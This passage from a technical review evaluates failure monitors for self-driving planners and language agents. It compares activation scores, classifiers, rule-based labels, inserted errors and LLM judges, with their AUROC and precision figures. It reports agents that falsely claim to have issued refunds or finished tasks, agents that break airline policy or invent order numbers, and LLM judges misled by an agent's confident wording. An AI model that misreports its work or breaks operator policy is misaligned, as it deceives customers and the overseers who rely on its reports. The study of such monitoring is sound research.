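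The density models also received very coarse summaries. Advani and colleagues averaged VAD's camera and bird's-eye-view features over the whole scene, which removes most information about where things are. A parked car directly ahead and one safely beside the road could produce nearly the same average. For LaneSegNet, they kept a rough grid of locations in the bird's-eye view, and its density model did much better. Averaging LaneSegNet's image features over each camera's whole view also reduced accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.636 instead of 0.679.

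If labels helped VAD as much as LaneSegNet, they would explain 14% to 23% of the difference between 0.526 and 0.844. This is only a rough estimate because the two models perform different tasks. Testing either a density model on the planning features or a classifier on the bird's-eye-view features would show how much of the difference comes from labels.

The most accurate monitor in the table uses 24 numbers that describe the car's motion, the driving command (such as to turn or go straight) and the planned path, and none of VAD's internal features. Adding 512 planning features brought no clear improvement, and neither did adding internal features to the monitor of LaneSegNet's output. Advani and colleagues therefore recommend testing any monitor of internal features against one that uses only visible information.

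The planned path is both an input to the monitor and part of the definition of failure, which risks circularity. The definition also counts some harmless differences as failures. Three seconds into the plan, 79% of planned positions were more than a meter ahead of or behind the human driver's, while only 32% were more than a meter to the side. Many of the failures may therefore be differences in timing, such as pulling away from a traffic light later than the human did.

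As a check, Advani and colleagues used two definitions of failure that depend on information the 24-number monitor doesn't receive. When failure meant touching the edge of the road where the human did not, the monitor's AUROC was 0.818, compared with 0.780 for the planning features alone. When failure meant passing within a meter of another road user, both scored about 0.70. Labeled errors help much less if the monitor lacks the information that determines failure.

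### Turns that make a monitor look better

In another test, failure meant that the planned path pointed more than 10 degrees away from the human driver's at the end of the three seconds. Classifiers did very well, with an AUROC of 0.910 for the planning features and 0.922 for the visible information. But a classifier that received only the driving command, which contains nothing about how well VAD planned the maneuver, still scored 0.795.

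Heading errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads, so a monitor that detects only turning can get a high AUROC. Similarly, in the towel task, a monitor that detected only the new starting position got a high AUROC.

When Advani and colleagues looked only at sharp turns, all the monitors performed near chance. The problem was milder for sideways errors. These occurred in 25% of frames on nearly straight paths and 53% on sharply curved ones, and the best AUROC fell to about 0.70 on the sharply curved paths.

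Knowing that turns are risky can still help an engineer decide where to collect more training data, or let a car slow down before turning. But a monitor that asks for help at every turn is of little use to a driver, and a simple rule could do the same job. Comparing monitors within each type of maneuver would show whether those trained on labeled errors have learned more than which maneuvers are risky.

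### From recorded drives to braking

All of these tests are open-loop, meaning that VAD plans a path but the car in the recording follows the human driver's path regardless. A small steering error therefore can't grow, and the planner can't correct it. A path 2 meters from the human's might also be safe.

In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a monitor, RiskMonitor, on labeled frames to predict whether a planned path will bring the car within a meter of another road user. One version uses the planner's internal features for the path and for each road user. The other also uses the distances between the planned path and the predicted paths of those road users.

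On recorded drives with VAD, the AUROC was 0.851 for the first version and 0.907 for the second. The audit, which also used the nuScenes collection of drives, reached only 0.70 for a similar definition of failure. Its monitor that read features of individual road users did no better than its other monitors. The two definitions of failure are not identical, but the gap in AUROC suggests that the audit's simple classifiers may have missed useful information inside VAD. Advani and colleagues acknowledge that more expressive monitors could give different results.

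Xiong and colleagues then tested RiskMonitor in a simulator that creates new camera images as the car moves, so the planner's driving affects its later inputs. When the predicted risk was high, the car braked to a standstill. With a different planner, UniAD, this cut the collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%.

The simulated scenarios were all designed to be dangerous, so a car that braked at the slightest doubt could also have avoided many of the collisions. Ordinary driving is a harder test of whether the alarms are justified. On the recorded drives, with a threshold that caught half of VAD's failures, 47% of RiskMonitor's alarms were correct. If every alarm triggered the brakes, the car would make about one needless stop for each useful one.

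### Failure types mined from logs

Labels can also be more informative than "success" or "failure". Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, used AI models to work out why recorded failures happened and gave the resulting list to a monitor. The method has three steps:

1. A vision-language model looks at key images from before and after each failure and writes a probable cause.
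2. A language model sorts the causes into named types, such as rear-end collisions or unsafe lane changes. It does this several times with differently worded prompts, then merges the results.
3. At runtime, a model receives recent images and the list of types, and judges whether a failure is likely.

The method is unsupervised in that nobody has to define or label the failure types, but it still requires a record of which recordings contain failures and when they happened. The driving data consisted of 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses by human drivers, because no public collection of self-driving failures was available. A second test used simulated collisions of an indoor robot, and its failure types included collisions with glass doors and blank walls.

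Gupta and colleagues compared their monitor with classifiers trained on labeled failures and with a language model that looks for anomalies using written examples of normal and anomalous scenes. Each cell gives the F1 score on familiar data, then on new data. The new data were videos from a separate crash collection and robot runs in a different building.

| Monitor | Crash videos | Indoor robot |
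|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on labeled failures | 65.3 / 25.2 | 78.8 / 22.4 |
| Language model looking for anomalies | 12.3 / 49.7 | 40.0 / 27.2 |
| Model judging danger, no failure types | 54.1 / 69.6 | 67.4 / 40.5 |
| Model judging danger, with failure types | 71.4 / 77.9 | 77.2 / 50.0 |

The trained classifiers did well on familiar data but poorly on new data, while the monitor with failure types came first or a close second throughout. Most of its advantage over the classifiers on new data came from the general-purpose model rather than the list of failure types. On the new crash videos, the model led the classifiers by 44 points without the list, and the list added another 8. For the indoor robot in a new building, the model led by 18 points and the list added 10.

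The anomaly detector did worse than the monitor without failure types in all four tests. Both used general-purpose models, so this suggests that asking about danger works better than asking what is unusual. But the prompts and inputs also differed, and F1 scores depend on how common failures are. If half the videos in a test contained crashes, flagging every video would give an F1 score of 67, close to the 69.6 for the monitor without failure types.

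The warnings on the crash videos came only 0.6 seconds ahead on average. That might be enough for automatic braking, but Kuhn notes that a person who has stopped paying attention to the road can need up to half a minute to regain control.

As in the robot tests on unseen tasks, the new data may contain only familiar kinds of failure, since rear-end collisions happen everywhere. The list of failure types can grow over time because the method sets aside recorded failures that fit none of them, but each new type has to happen at least once before it can be added.

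## Language agents: a reference built from successful runs

Naagarajan and Streif designed their monitor for silent failures, in which an agent misses its goal without crashing or raising an alarm. One example is the airline agent that politely transferred a customer instead of changing the reservation. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes another, in which a customer asks an airline agent to cancel a reservation against the airline's policy. The agent cancels it, and the conversation ends smoothly. In both cases the transcript looks fine, and only the database shows the failure.

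### Tasks graded by the final database

The 2026 monitor was tested on *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of 50 airline and 115 retail tasks. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database. Each task has only one correct final database. A run succeeds if the final database matches it and the agent has told the customer everything the task requires, such as the size of a refund.

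Some runs pass this check without being real successes. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could return an item without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the policy but leaves the database in the correct state. An agent that does nothing can also pass, because some customers ask for changes that the policy forbids. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returns empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks. Naagarajan and Streif's main test used a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, as the agent, and it passed only 23% of its airline runs.

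A reference built from runs graded as successful may include runs in which the agent did very little, and a correct refusal can end in the same hand-off as a failure. The grading also contains mistakes. According to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page that compares agents on the benchmark, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies.

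### The main test

The monitor's score, z, is the distance of a step's last-layer activations from their average in successful runs. An ordinary step scores about 1. A run gets the score of its most unusual step because averaging across steps can hide a bad one. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) averaged numerical summaries of the text in an agent's steps and found that this made abnormal runs look like valid ones.

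Naagarajan and Streif ran the agent four times on each of the 165 tasks. It succeeded in 46 of 200 airline runs and 18 of 460 retail runs. They compared the internal score with transcript length, the number of steps, and a text score. To compute the text score, they converted the agent's messages into a list of numbers representing their meaning, then measured its distance from the average of successful runs.

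| Score | AUROC, all runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Step count | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Text similarity | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |

The internal score also beat detectors that look for repeated actions and a language model asked to judge each transcript. Its lead over text similarity is statistically clear, but pooling the airline and retail domains exaggerates it. The lead is 0.09 in one domain and 0.18 in the other, but 0.24 when they are pooled. The text score does worse on the pooled runs than on either domain alone, probably because typical distances differ between airline and retail conversations.

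The internal score's lead over step count is less certain. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.708 to 0.857 for the internal score and 0.652 to 0.777 for step count), and Naagarajan and Streif report no direct test between the two. The difference on airline tasks is only 0.014, so most of the advantage comes from retail, where there were only 18 successes.

Scoring a run by its most unusual step also gives longer runs more chances to get a high score. To control for this, Naagarajan and Streif predicted each run's score from its transcript length and subtracted the prediction. The internal AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.679, losing over a third of its advantage over guessing. They did not make the same correction for step count, which was the stronger baseline.

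The text score depended heavily on which model played the customer. When an open model replaced GPT-4o in that role, the text score's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while the internal score's rose slightly, from 0.781 to 0.810. A company that wants to monitor text would therefore need to test the text score on conversations with real customers.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

Like the monitor that detected only crumpled towels, a language-agent monitor can also get a high AUROC by recognizing hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempted two coding tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.9 over the 20 runs, without using any information about what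 the agent did in them.

They found the same pattern on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. They predicted each run's outcome using only the results of the same agent's other attempts at the same task. Across 18 combinations of domain, model and settings, the median AUROC was 0.855, higher than the internal score's 0.787 on τ-bench.

The 660 runs in the main test are similarly structured, with four attempts per task, so each success can be paired with at most three failures at the same task. At most 192 of the 38,144 success-failure pairs (0.5%) therefore come from the same task. The AUROC is based almost entirely on comparisons between different tasks, and Naagarajan and Streif don't report one for attempts at the same task. When scoring a successful run, they left it out of the reference, but other successes at the same task could remain, which may make that task look more familiar.

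How much this matters depends on what the monitor is for. Knowing which tasks usually fail helps a person choose which finished runs to review, but someone deciding whether to interrupt a run needs to know whether this attempt is going worse than other attempts at the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that early in a run, monitors were barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.55 within tasks. In one collection of coding runs, it rose to 0.65 after 20 turns. The internal score may do better than these early monitors because it uses the whole run, but it would come too late to interrupt the run.

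### Stopping early and answering wrongly

Most failures in the main test were omissions, in which the agent stopped while it could still complete the task. Naagarajan and Streif replayed the 596 failed runs and found only 66 in which some action had made the goal impossible to reach.

An omission is relatively easy to detect if giving up involves a kind of step that successful runs seldom contain. For example, an agent about to hand over a customer is doing something different from one about to change a booking. But an agent that calculates a wrong total takes the same kind of step as one that calculates the right total, so their activations may differ only slightly.

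Results from other tasks fit this explanation. Naagarajan and Streif gave agents a calculator and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. In these tasks, a silent failure is a confident wrong answer. Across seven combinations of model and task, the internal score's AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.81, and only one combination scored higher than the 0.787 for customer service. Wrong answers seemed to disturb several steps slightly. For the largest model on GSM8K, averaging the scores of the three most unusual steps instead of using only the highest score raised the AUROC from 0.809 to 0.853.

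*Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes coding agents that misread a task early, then produce short runs that end in a wrong solution. When they repeat the task, they tend to arrive at the same wrong fix. Such an agent may do competent work on the wrong problem, and each step can look like one from a successful run.

However, wrong actions are sometimes easier to detect than giving up. In an earlier set of 165 runs, the internal score had an AUROC of 0.902 for failures in which the agent tried to make a wrong change to the database, and 0.763 for those in which it gave up. Some of the wrong changes used invented details. One agent tried to exchange items from order #W0000000, which it had never looked up. The request looked normal, but the activations were very unusual. Some of the runs in which the agent gave up consisted of a single hand-off, which gave the monitor little to measure. Detection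 depends on whether a failed run contains a step unlike those in successful runs, which can be true of either kind of failure.

An invented order number also causes an error message, and the agent may react to that message. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated an explicit tool error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. Part of the internal score may therefore reflect errors that a simple rule could find in the logs. On the earlier 165 runs, checking only whether any tool had returned an error gave an AUROC of 0.684.

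Naagarajan and Streif removed every run with a tool error from a combined set of old and new runs, which left 73 failures and 62 successes. The internal AUROC fell to 0.624, with a confidence interval of 0.523 to 0.720. Among these runs, a failed run scores higher than a successful one only about 62% of the time.

Newer models also fail in a different mix of ways. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 runs on τ²-bench by models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The models failed 1,730 runs (18%), compared with 90% in the main test above. In 45% of airline failures and 47% of retail failures, the agent claimed to have done something it had not, such as issuing a refund. In 38% of airline failures and 28% of retail failures, it admitted it could not finish or handed the customer over. The internal score's results come mostly from a model that gave up, so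 they may not carry over to models that more often claim success.

### Adding failures to the reference

The main test assumes every run in the reference succeeded. To see what happens when some failed, Naagarajan and Streif used the earlier set of 165 runs, of which 21 succeeded. They added one to nine randomly chosen failures to the 21 successes, refitted the scores, and tested them on the remaining runs. They repeated this 50 times for each number of failures.

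| Failures added to 21 successes | Share of the reference | Internal score, AUROC | Text score, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.842 | 0.857 |
| 1 | 4.5% | 0.846 | 0.852 |
| 2 | 8.7% | 0.844 | 0.844 |
| 5 | 19.2% | 0.848 | 0.816 |
| 9 | 30% | 0.849 | 0.753 |

The internal score barely changed, while the text score lost about 0.10. Naagarajan and Streif attribute the difference to how each reference is built. The internal reference averages over steps, and most steps in a failed run are normal because an agent that gives up usually works normally until then. The text reference has one entry per run, so the distinctive wording of a hand-off directly affects the average.

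Suppose each of 30 runs has five steps, and nine runs fail with one abnormal step each. Then 30% of the text entries come from failures, but only 9 of the 150 steps, or 6%, are abnormal.

In the water-plant experiments, methods that summarized the data as a whole were more stable under contamination than those that looked for close neighbors. Both agent scores here measure distance from an average, but only the internal one stayed stable, so tolerance for contamination also depends on whether the average is taken over steps or over runs.

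The AUROC of 0.842 is an in-sample figure. Each success was part of the reference that scored it, which made it look more normal than a new success would. When Naagarajan and Streif held each success out in turn, the AUROC on the same runs was 0.781 for the internal score and 0.805 for the text score. They did not hold successes out in the contamination test, so that test is better evidence of the internal score's stability than of its accuracy on new runs.

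AUROC also doesn't measure how contamination changes the threshold. Suppose every failure scores higher than every success, so AUROC is a perfect 1. With 21 clean successes and a 10% false-alarm target, the conformal threshold is the 20th-lowest score, and the monitor catches every failure. If the reference set also includes nine failures mistaken for successes, the threshold becomes the 28th-lowest of 30 scores, which is the seventh-lowest failure score. A new failure then has only a 3 in 10 chance of exceeding the threshold, so recall falls from 100% to 30% even though the ranking is still perfect.

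Naagarajan and Streif did not test a reference built from all episodes. For these 165 runs, 87% of the episodes in it would be failures, far more than the 30% they tried. By the same five-step arithmetic, only 17% of the steps would be abnormal, so the internal score might still work. But 27 of the 144 failed runs had only one step, so they had no normal steps to dilute the failure. Steps found only in successes, such as completed bookings, might also look abnormal.

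### Training on labeled failures

The earlier set of runs also provides a comparison with labeled failures. Naagarajan and Streif trained a linear classifier, or probe, on each run's average activations, and a second classifier to weight the internal score, the text score and the check for tool errors. The label-free version of this combination, or fusion, weights the three scores equally.

| Monitor | Uses labeled failures | AUROC, successes in the reference | AUROC, successes held out |
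|---|---|---|---|
| Internal score | No | 0.842 | 0.781 |
| Probe on activations | Yes | Not applicable | 0.793 |
| Fusion, equal weights | No | 0.859 | 0.813 |
| Fusion, learned weights | Yes | 0.862 | Not reported |

Naagarajan and Streif conclude that labels add almost nothing here, and that the probe does worse than the internal score (0.793 against 0.842). But the probe was tested on runs it had not been trained on, while the internal score's reference included the successful runs it was tested on. With successes held out, the internal score drops to 0.781, slightly below the probe.

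The two fusion results are more comparable because both use scores fitted on all 21 successes. They suggest that equal weights are good enough for combining three existing scores. Labels might still help a monitor learn new features, but the fusion experiment did not test this.

The experiment had only 21 successes, too few to detect a modest benefit from labels. The probe had to learn a weight for each of 4,096 activations from about 17 successes at a time, with about four left for testing. Naagarajan and Streif found that confidence intervals on this set were about 0.2 wide, many times larger than the differences in the table. The probe also received activations averaged over the whole run, while the internal score uses the most unusual step, so the two methods differed in more than their use of labels.

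Probes look more promising with more data. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 800 labeled episodes for each of six combinations of a small language model and an environment, either a crafting game or a simulated shop. They tested each probe on held-out tasks. The probes could often predict failure from the first or second round, when observable behavior still revealed little.

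Ruan and colleagues used these predictions to stop failing episodes early. With a target of letting 90% of successful episodes finish, this saved up to 60% of the text the models would have generated in one environment and up to 55% in the other. They did not compare the probes with a success-only score on the same activations, so it is still unknown how much the labels help. Predictions from the first round may also mostly reflect how hard the task is.

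### Agents that rarely succeed

A success-only reference is hard to build for a weak agent because it rarely succeeds. Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, succeeded in only 3 of 50 airline runs. Naagarajan and Streif ran it 55 more times and got three more successes. At that rate, collecting 64 successes would take about 1,100 runs on the same 50 tasks, and many of the successes would probably be repeats of the few tasks it could do. A monitor using that reference might flag every run on a harder task as abnormal, even when the agent completed the task.

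This is the reverse of the problem with robots, where a policy that rarely fails provides too few failures to train on. The shortage of successful runs should ease as agents improve. Agents succeeded in 82% of the runs that Advani studied. But many of the best models are available only through online services that don't give customers the models' activations. Those customers would have to rely on text and tool errors, or on a monitor run by the model's developer.

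Setting a reliable threshold takes more successes than fitting the score does. When Naagarajan and Streif fitted the internal score to random subsets of the 21 successes, its AUROC stayed between 0.81 and 0.84 with as few as five successes and was 0.803 with three. AUROC measures only how well the score ranks runs, so these figures don't test a threshold.

Ruan and colleagues show how much data a stronger guarantee needs. Suppose an operator has already chosen a threshold and tests it on n new successes. Even if the monitor flags none of them, the lowest false-alarm rate that the operator can guarantee with 95% confidence is

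1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 21 successes, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 13%, so the operator couldn't guarantee a 10% rate however good the score was. With 64, the bound is 4.6%. A 10% guarantee requires at least 29 successes. The conformal rule needs only nine for a 10% target, but it bounds the average rate over possible calibration sets, while this guarantee applies to the particular threshold the operator has chosen.

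### Outdated references

An agent's normal behavior can change after the reference is collected. Naagarajan and Streif simulated a small change by raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choices more random. They ran the airline tasks three more times, producing 150 new runs, 41 of them successful.

| Runs scored | Reference | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original successes | 0.818 |
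| Higher temperature | Original successes | 0.793 |
| Higher temperature | New successes | 0.814 |

They conclude that the old reference lowered accuracy and that recalibration restored it. But the differences are small, and the way successes were scored could explain them. The 0.818 is an in-sample figure, and the 0.814 appears to be one too. The 0.793 is not, because none of the new successes was in the old reference. Holding successes out lowered the AUROC by 0.061 in the larger set of runs, so a drop of 0.025 could occur even if the reference were not outdated.

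The test is also mild because the model, instructions and tools stayed the same. A new model version could change what each activation means, which would make the old averages useless. Naagarajan and Streif say that the reference is no longer valid when the agent changes, and recommend calibrating each deployment separately and checking it regularly.

An outdated reference can also cause false alarms without affecting AUROC. If a change raises every run's score by 0.5, the ranking stays the same but many more successes exceed the old threshold. An operator can check for this by measuring how many recent successes the monitor flags, which requires no labeled failures.

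### Precision when failures are rare

In the earlier set of runs, 97.8% of the fusion monitor's alarms were correct with a 10% false-alarm rate. Most of that precision came from the failure rate of 87%, since even random alarms would have been correct 87% of the time. For a failure rate q, the expected precision is

precision = recall × q / [recall × q + false-alarm rate × (1 − q)]

The fusion monitor's recall of 63.2% gives the precisions quoted earlier, 0.25 if 5% of runs fail and 0.06 if 1% do. A stricter threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate has a recall of 57.6% and gives better precision:

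| Share of runs that fail | Precision, 10% false alarms | Precision, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 87% (the earlier test set) | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 18% (newer models on τ²-bench) | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.10 |

Every row except the first is calculated as if recall stays the same when failures become rarer, which is optimistic because the remaining failures may be subtler. The recall also comes from scores whose reference included the test successes, and from conversations with GPT-4o as the customer, where the text score worked unusually well. The internal score alone had a recall of 55.6% at the 10% setting, which would lower precision to 0.23 when 5% of runs fail and 0.05 when 1% do.

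Naagarajan and Streif recommend ranking runs for human review, and Advani measured how well a simple text classifier trained on labeled runs can do this. Advani used it to find false claims of success, which made up about 7% of the runs when other failures were excluded. Of the runs ranked in the top 5%, 72% were false claims, and of those in the top 10%, half were. In 1,000 such runs, a reviewer would find about 36 false claims in the top 50, compared with three or four in 50 chosen at random.

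## Language agents: where the labels of failure come from

Advani's classifier learned from benchmark runs in which a program had checked the final state. Most agents in ordinary use have no such check, so their builders write rules about what a normal run looks like, insert errors into correct runs, or use a language model to label runs. Each method can mislabel a merely unusual run as a failure, and a monitor trained on those labels will learn the same mistake.

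### Rules about how a run should look

Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, collected runs from two systems in which several agents share a task. One answers questions about the stock market, and the other researches and writes documents. A script labeled a run anomalous if it met any of three conditions:

1. Drift: the run departed from the sequence of agents and tools that an annotator expected for that question.
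2. Error: any step returned an error status.
3. Cycle: any agent or tool ran more than once.

The paper lists 4,275 runs in the stock-market dataset, but its 1,804 normal and 2,921 anomalous runs add up to 4,725. The total of 4,725 is almost certainly right, because 525 questions, three system prompts and three language models give exactly that many combinations. The listed figure probably has two digits swapped. The second dataset has 894 runs, of which 573 are anomalous.

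| Detector | Data used for fitting | Accuracy, stock market | Accuracy, research and writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | Normal and anomalous runs, labeled | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| SVDD (a tight boundary around normal runs) | Normal runs only | 96.5% | 89.6% |
| K-means (groups of similar runs) | All runs, unlabeled | 85.3% | 83.0% |
| Flagging every run | None | 61.8% | 64.1% |

Adding labeled anomalies to the normal runs improved accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on one dataset and 5.2 on the other. All three detectors relied on labels to some extent, because Pathak and colleagues tuned the detectors' settings on labeled validation runs.

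The high accuracies may mostly show that the detectors can reconstruct the rules. Their inputs include the total number of steps and the number of different steps. If the total is larger, a step was repeated, which is close to the definition of a cycle. Both counts were among the most influential inputs for XGBoost and SVDD. The anomalies these detectors missed tended to be short runs that took a wrong path without repeating a step or causing an error, so they looked normal.

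Pathak and colleagues don't report how many anomalous runs answered the user's question. Their list of silent failures includes answers that leave out requested information, but none of the three rules checks for this. The rules can also flag good runs. An agent comparing two companies' share prices might reasonably look up each company with the same tool, and the script would label that run a cycle.

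George, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, labeled repetition by hand in what appears to be the same stock-market system. They counted a cycle as bad only if the agent hit a limit on repeated steps or kept regenerating information it already had. By that definition, 57 of their 1,575 runs (3.6%) had bad cycles, while the stricter rule found cycles in 1,484 of 4,725 runs (31%). The runs are not identical, so the definition may not explain the whole gap. George and colleagues also treated a run as healthy if the agent recovered from an error and answered correctly, whereas the script would label it anomalous.

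Finding only the bad cycles is harder. A detector that looked for repeated sequences of calls caught 88% of them, but only 30% of its alarms were correct. When the detector also required similar content, 62% of its alarms were correct and it still caught 86% of the bad cycles. Similar content alone was a poor guide, partly because a text-comparison model scores the price histories of two different companies as very similar. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a detector for endless loops that similarly filters out legitimate repetition, such as reading successive pages of results.

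Repetition is an even weaker sign of failure when agents fail by giving up. Naagarajan and Streif reimplemented the repetition detector for their 660 customer-service runs, counting identical tool calls and repeated moves between the same tools. A monitor that flagged any such repetition would catch 27.2% of failed runs and wrongly flag 14.1% of successful ones. The detector's AUROC was 0.570, and adding a check for repeated text raised it to 0.670.

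Operators care about some rules even when the outcome is correct. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) checked customer-service runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet against the agent's instructions. Of 58 runs with a perfect outcome, 48 broke at least one rule. Across all the Claude runs, the most common violation was sending the customer a message and calling a tool at the same time, which doesn't necessarily affect the outcome. Others, such as skipping a required policy check, are more serious. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a correct end state reached by a wrong procedure.

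An operator can reasonably want alarms for procedure violations, but should label these violations separately from failed tasks. If only runs without violations counted as successes, 10 of the 58 runs would remain in the reference, and the monitor might flag many runs that gave customers what they needed.

### Errors inserted into correct runs

A builder who inserts an error knows exactly where it is, so the labels are cheap and precise. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, began with about 34,000 correct runs in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and simulated physical tasks. They turned each one into an anomalous run in three steps:

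1. They picked a step, usually in the middle of the run.
2. They changed that step, for example by giving a tool the wrong input, adding a pointless detour, or announcing that the task was finished while telling the agent to carry on.
3. A language model wrote the rest of the run so that it followed from the change.

The method produced 31,742 anomalous runs, which Liu and colleagues paired with the originals. About a third of the anomalous runs are detours that still complete the task, and others continue after the task is done, so "anomalous" often means inefficient, as with the rules for cycles.

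They then trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to label runs and locate the errors. Training raised its F1 score, averaged over normal and anomalous runs, from 70.4% to 81.8%. The trained model found the right step and gave a matching description of the error in 53.8% of cases, up from 5.5%. A version trained without physical tasks scored 83.1% on them, almost the same as the 83.8% for a version trained on every domain.

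The transfer result shows that the detector learned something general, but that could be a feature shared by the inserted errors. All the domains used the same procedure for inserting errors, and Liu and colleagues did not test the detector on naturally occurring failures. They found one shortcut in early experiments, where models named the correct step about 71.5% of the time, often without identifying what was wrong with it. The final test therefore also requires a description of the error. The detector might also recognize the writing of the model that completed the altered runs, since the original runs came from another source.

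*DriftNet* (2026) reports a similar problem in data for detecting prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. A language model generated all the runs, each set in one of many fictional worlds. The world alone predicted whether a run contained an attack with 86.9% accuracy, compared with 55.0% for always choosing the more common label. That accuracy was measured on tasks absent from the training data, so separating training and test tasks did not remove the shortcut.

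*Trajectory Guard* avoids inserted errors during training. It learns from 5,752 good plans by minimizing the sum of two losses:

loss = mismatch loss + 0.5 × reconstruction loss

The mismatch loss brings the numerical summary of a plan close to the summary of its own task and pushes it away from those of other tasks. Its negative examples are good plans paired with the wrong task. The reconstruction loss trains the network to compress a plan and rebuild its steps in order, much as SelfOracle rebuilds images of the road. This training doesn't need scrambled plans, because the network should rebuild a badly ordered plan poorly.

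Inserted errors are used to choose the threshold and test the monitor. GPT-5 created these errors by adding one to three wrong steps to good plans. In one example, a telecom customer wanted to check roaming charges and upgrade a phone, and GPT-5 added a step to search for new applications to download.

| Test data | Failures | Successes | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans with steps inserted by GPT-5 | 836 | 1,000 | 91% | 94% |
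| RAS-Eval, a collection of security failures | 3,802 | 0 | 86% | Not measurable |
| Who&When, logs of failed multi-agent runs | 184 | 0 | 92% | Not measurable |

The last two rows are weak evidence that the monitor works on real failures, because flagging every run would give a recall of 100%. Two of the language models used for comparison did reach 100% on Who&When. The monitor's precision also falls on plans with more than ten steps, because it has trouble rebuilding long valid ones. It may therefore have flagged some plans with inserted steps, and some real failures if those were also long, for their length alone. The paper acknowledges that testing on errors generated by GPT-5 risks circularity.

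Inserted errors can also differ in kind from those that occur in practice. *DataTrace* (2026) compared faults inserted into data-processing systems with ten real incidents. The real faults were almost all logic mistakes with no visible symptoms, while the inserted ones included structural faults, some of which caused explicit errors. The two sets had no type of fault in common. The same AI models did best on both, so inserted faults may still be useful for comparing systems even if they don't represent typical failures.

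### Language models as judges

Labels can also come from asking a language model whether a run succeeded, which requires no rules or inserted errors. Naagarajan and Streif gave the transcripts of their 660 runs to Mistral-Small-24B, a small open model, and asked for a failure score from 0 to 100. The model gave 640 runs a score of 100, including all 64 successes, and the other 20 a score of 0. They then asked for a yes-or-no verdict and used the probability of the "failed" answer as the score. The AUROC was 0.433, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.358 to 0.501, so the model did no better than guessing.

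They attribute this to the transcript not showing the final database. The experiment used one judge and one prompt, so a stronger model might do better, especially if it could inspect the database.

Advani tested how well five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with five prompts, could distinguish real successes from false ones, in which the agent claimed to have completed a task it had not. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading transcripts without the agent's closing message, had an AUROC of only 0.640. Giving Claude the benchmark's full description of the task did not help (0.632), so not knowing what the task required does not fully explain the judges' poor performance.

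The agent's wording seems to have misled the judges. When Advani compared false successes with failures that the agent had admitted, every judge rated the admitted failures as more likely to be failures. A simple text classifier trained on labeled runs did better than the judges, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on new tasks. Its AUROC fell to 0.70 or less when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

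The paper also reports that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of human review. This comparison is unfair to the judge because the published precision and recall imply that almost half the runs in its test set were false successes, compared with about 7% in the classifier's. Flagging 5% of the judge's set could catch at most about 11% of its false successes, however good the judge was. This difference between the test sets doesn't bias the AUROC comparison.

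Judges' labels could badly distort a success-only reference. If a builder kept only the runs that Mistral scored as 0, the reference would contain 20 runs, all of them failures. In Advani's data, a judge that accepted every false success but rejected all other failures would produce a reference with 8,146 real successes and 616 false ones. The false successes would make up only 7% of the reference, but they all resemble each other, so the monitor could learn to treat a confident false claim as normal. The internal score's tolerance for contamination may not prevent this, because Naagarajan and Streif added failures at random rather than choosing those most likely to fool a judge.

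Judges have done better on web-browsing tasks. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared their verdicts with expert labels and found that none had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge called successful had failed. In a later test on the same benchmark, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found that judges that write out their verdicts had precisions of 77–89% but recognized only 35–65% of the real successes. A reference built from the runs they called successful would therefore be 11–23% failures. If the successes it left out were the less typical ones, the monitor would raise more false alarms.

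The same judges detected needless repetition well, with F1 scores of 84–90%, but detected unintended side effects poorly, with scores of 27–34%. They were much more reliable at identifying whether a run looked unusual than at identifying what it had changed.

Human labels have limits too. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of annotators watched recordings of phone agents and agreed in 88.4% of cases on whether the agent had succeeded. They settled their disagreements by discussion.

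### Outcomes checked by a program

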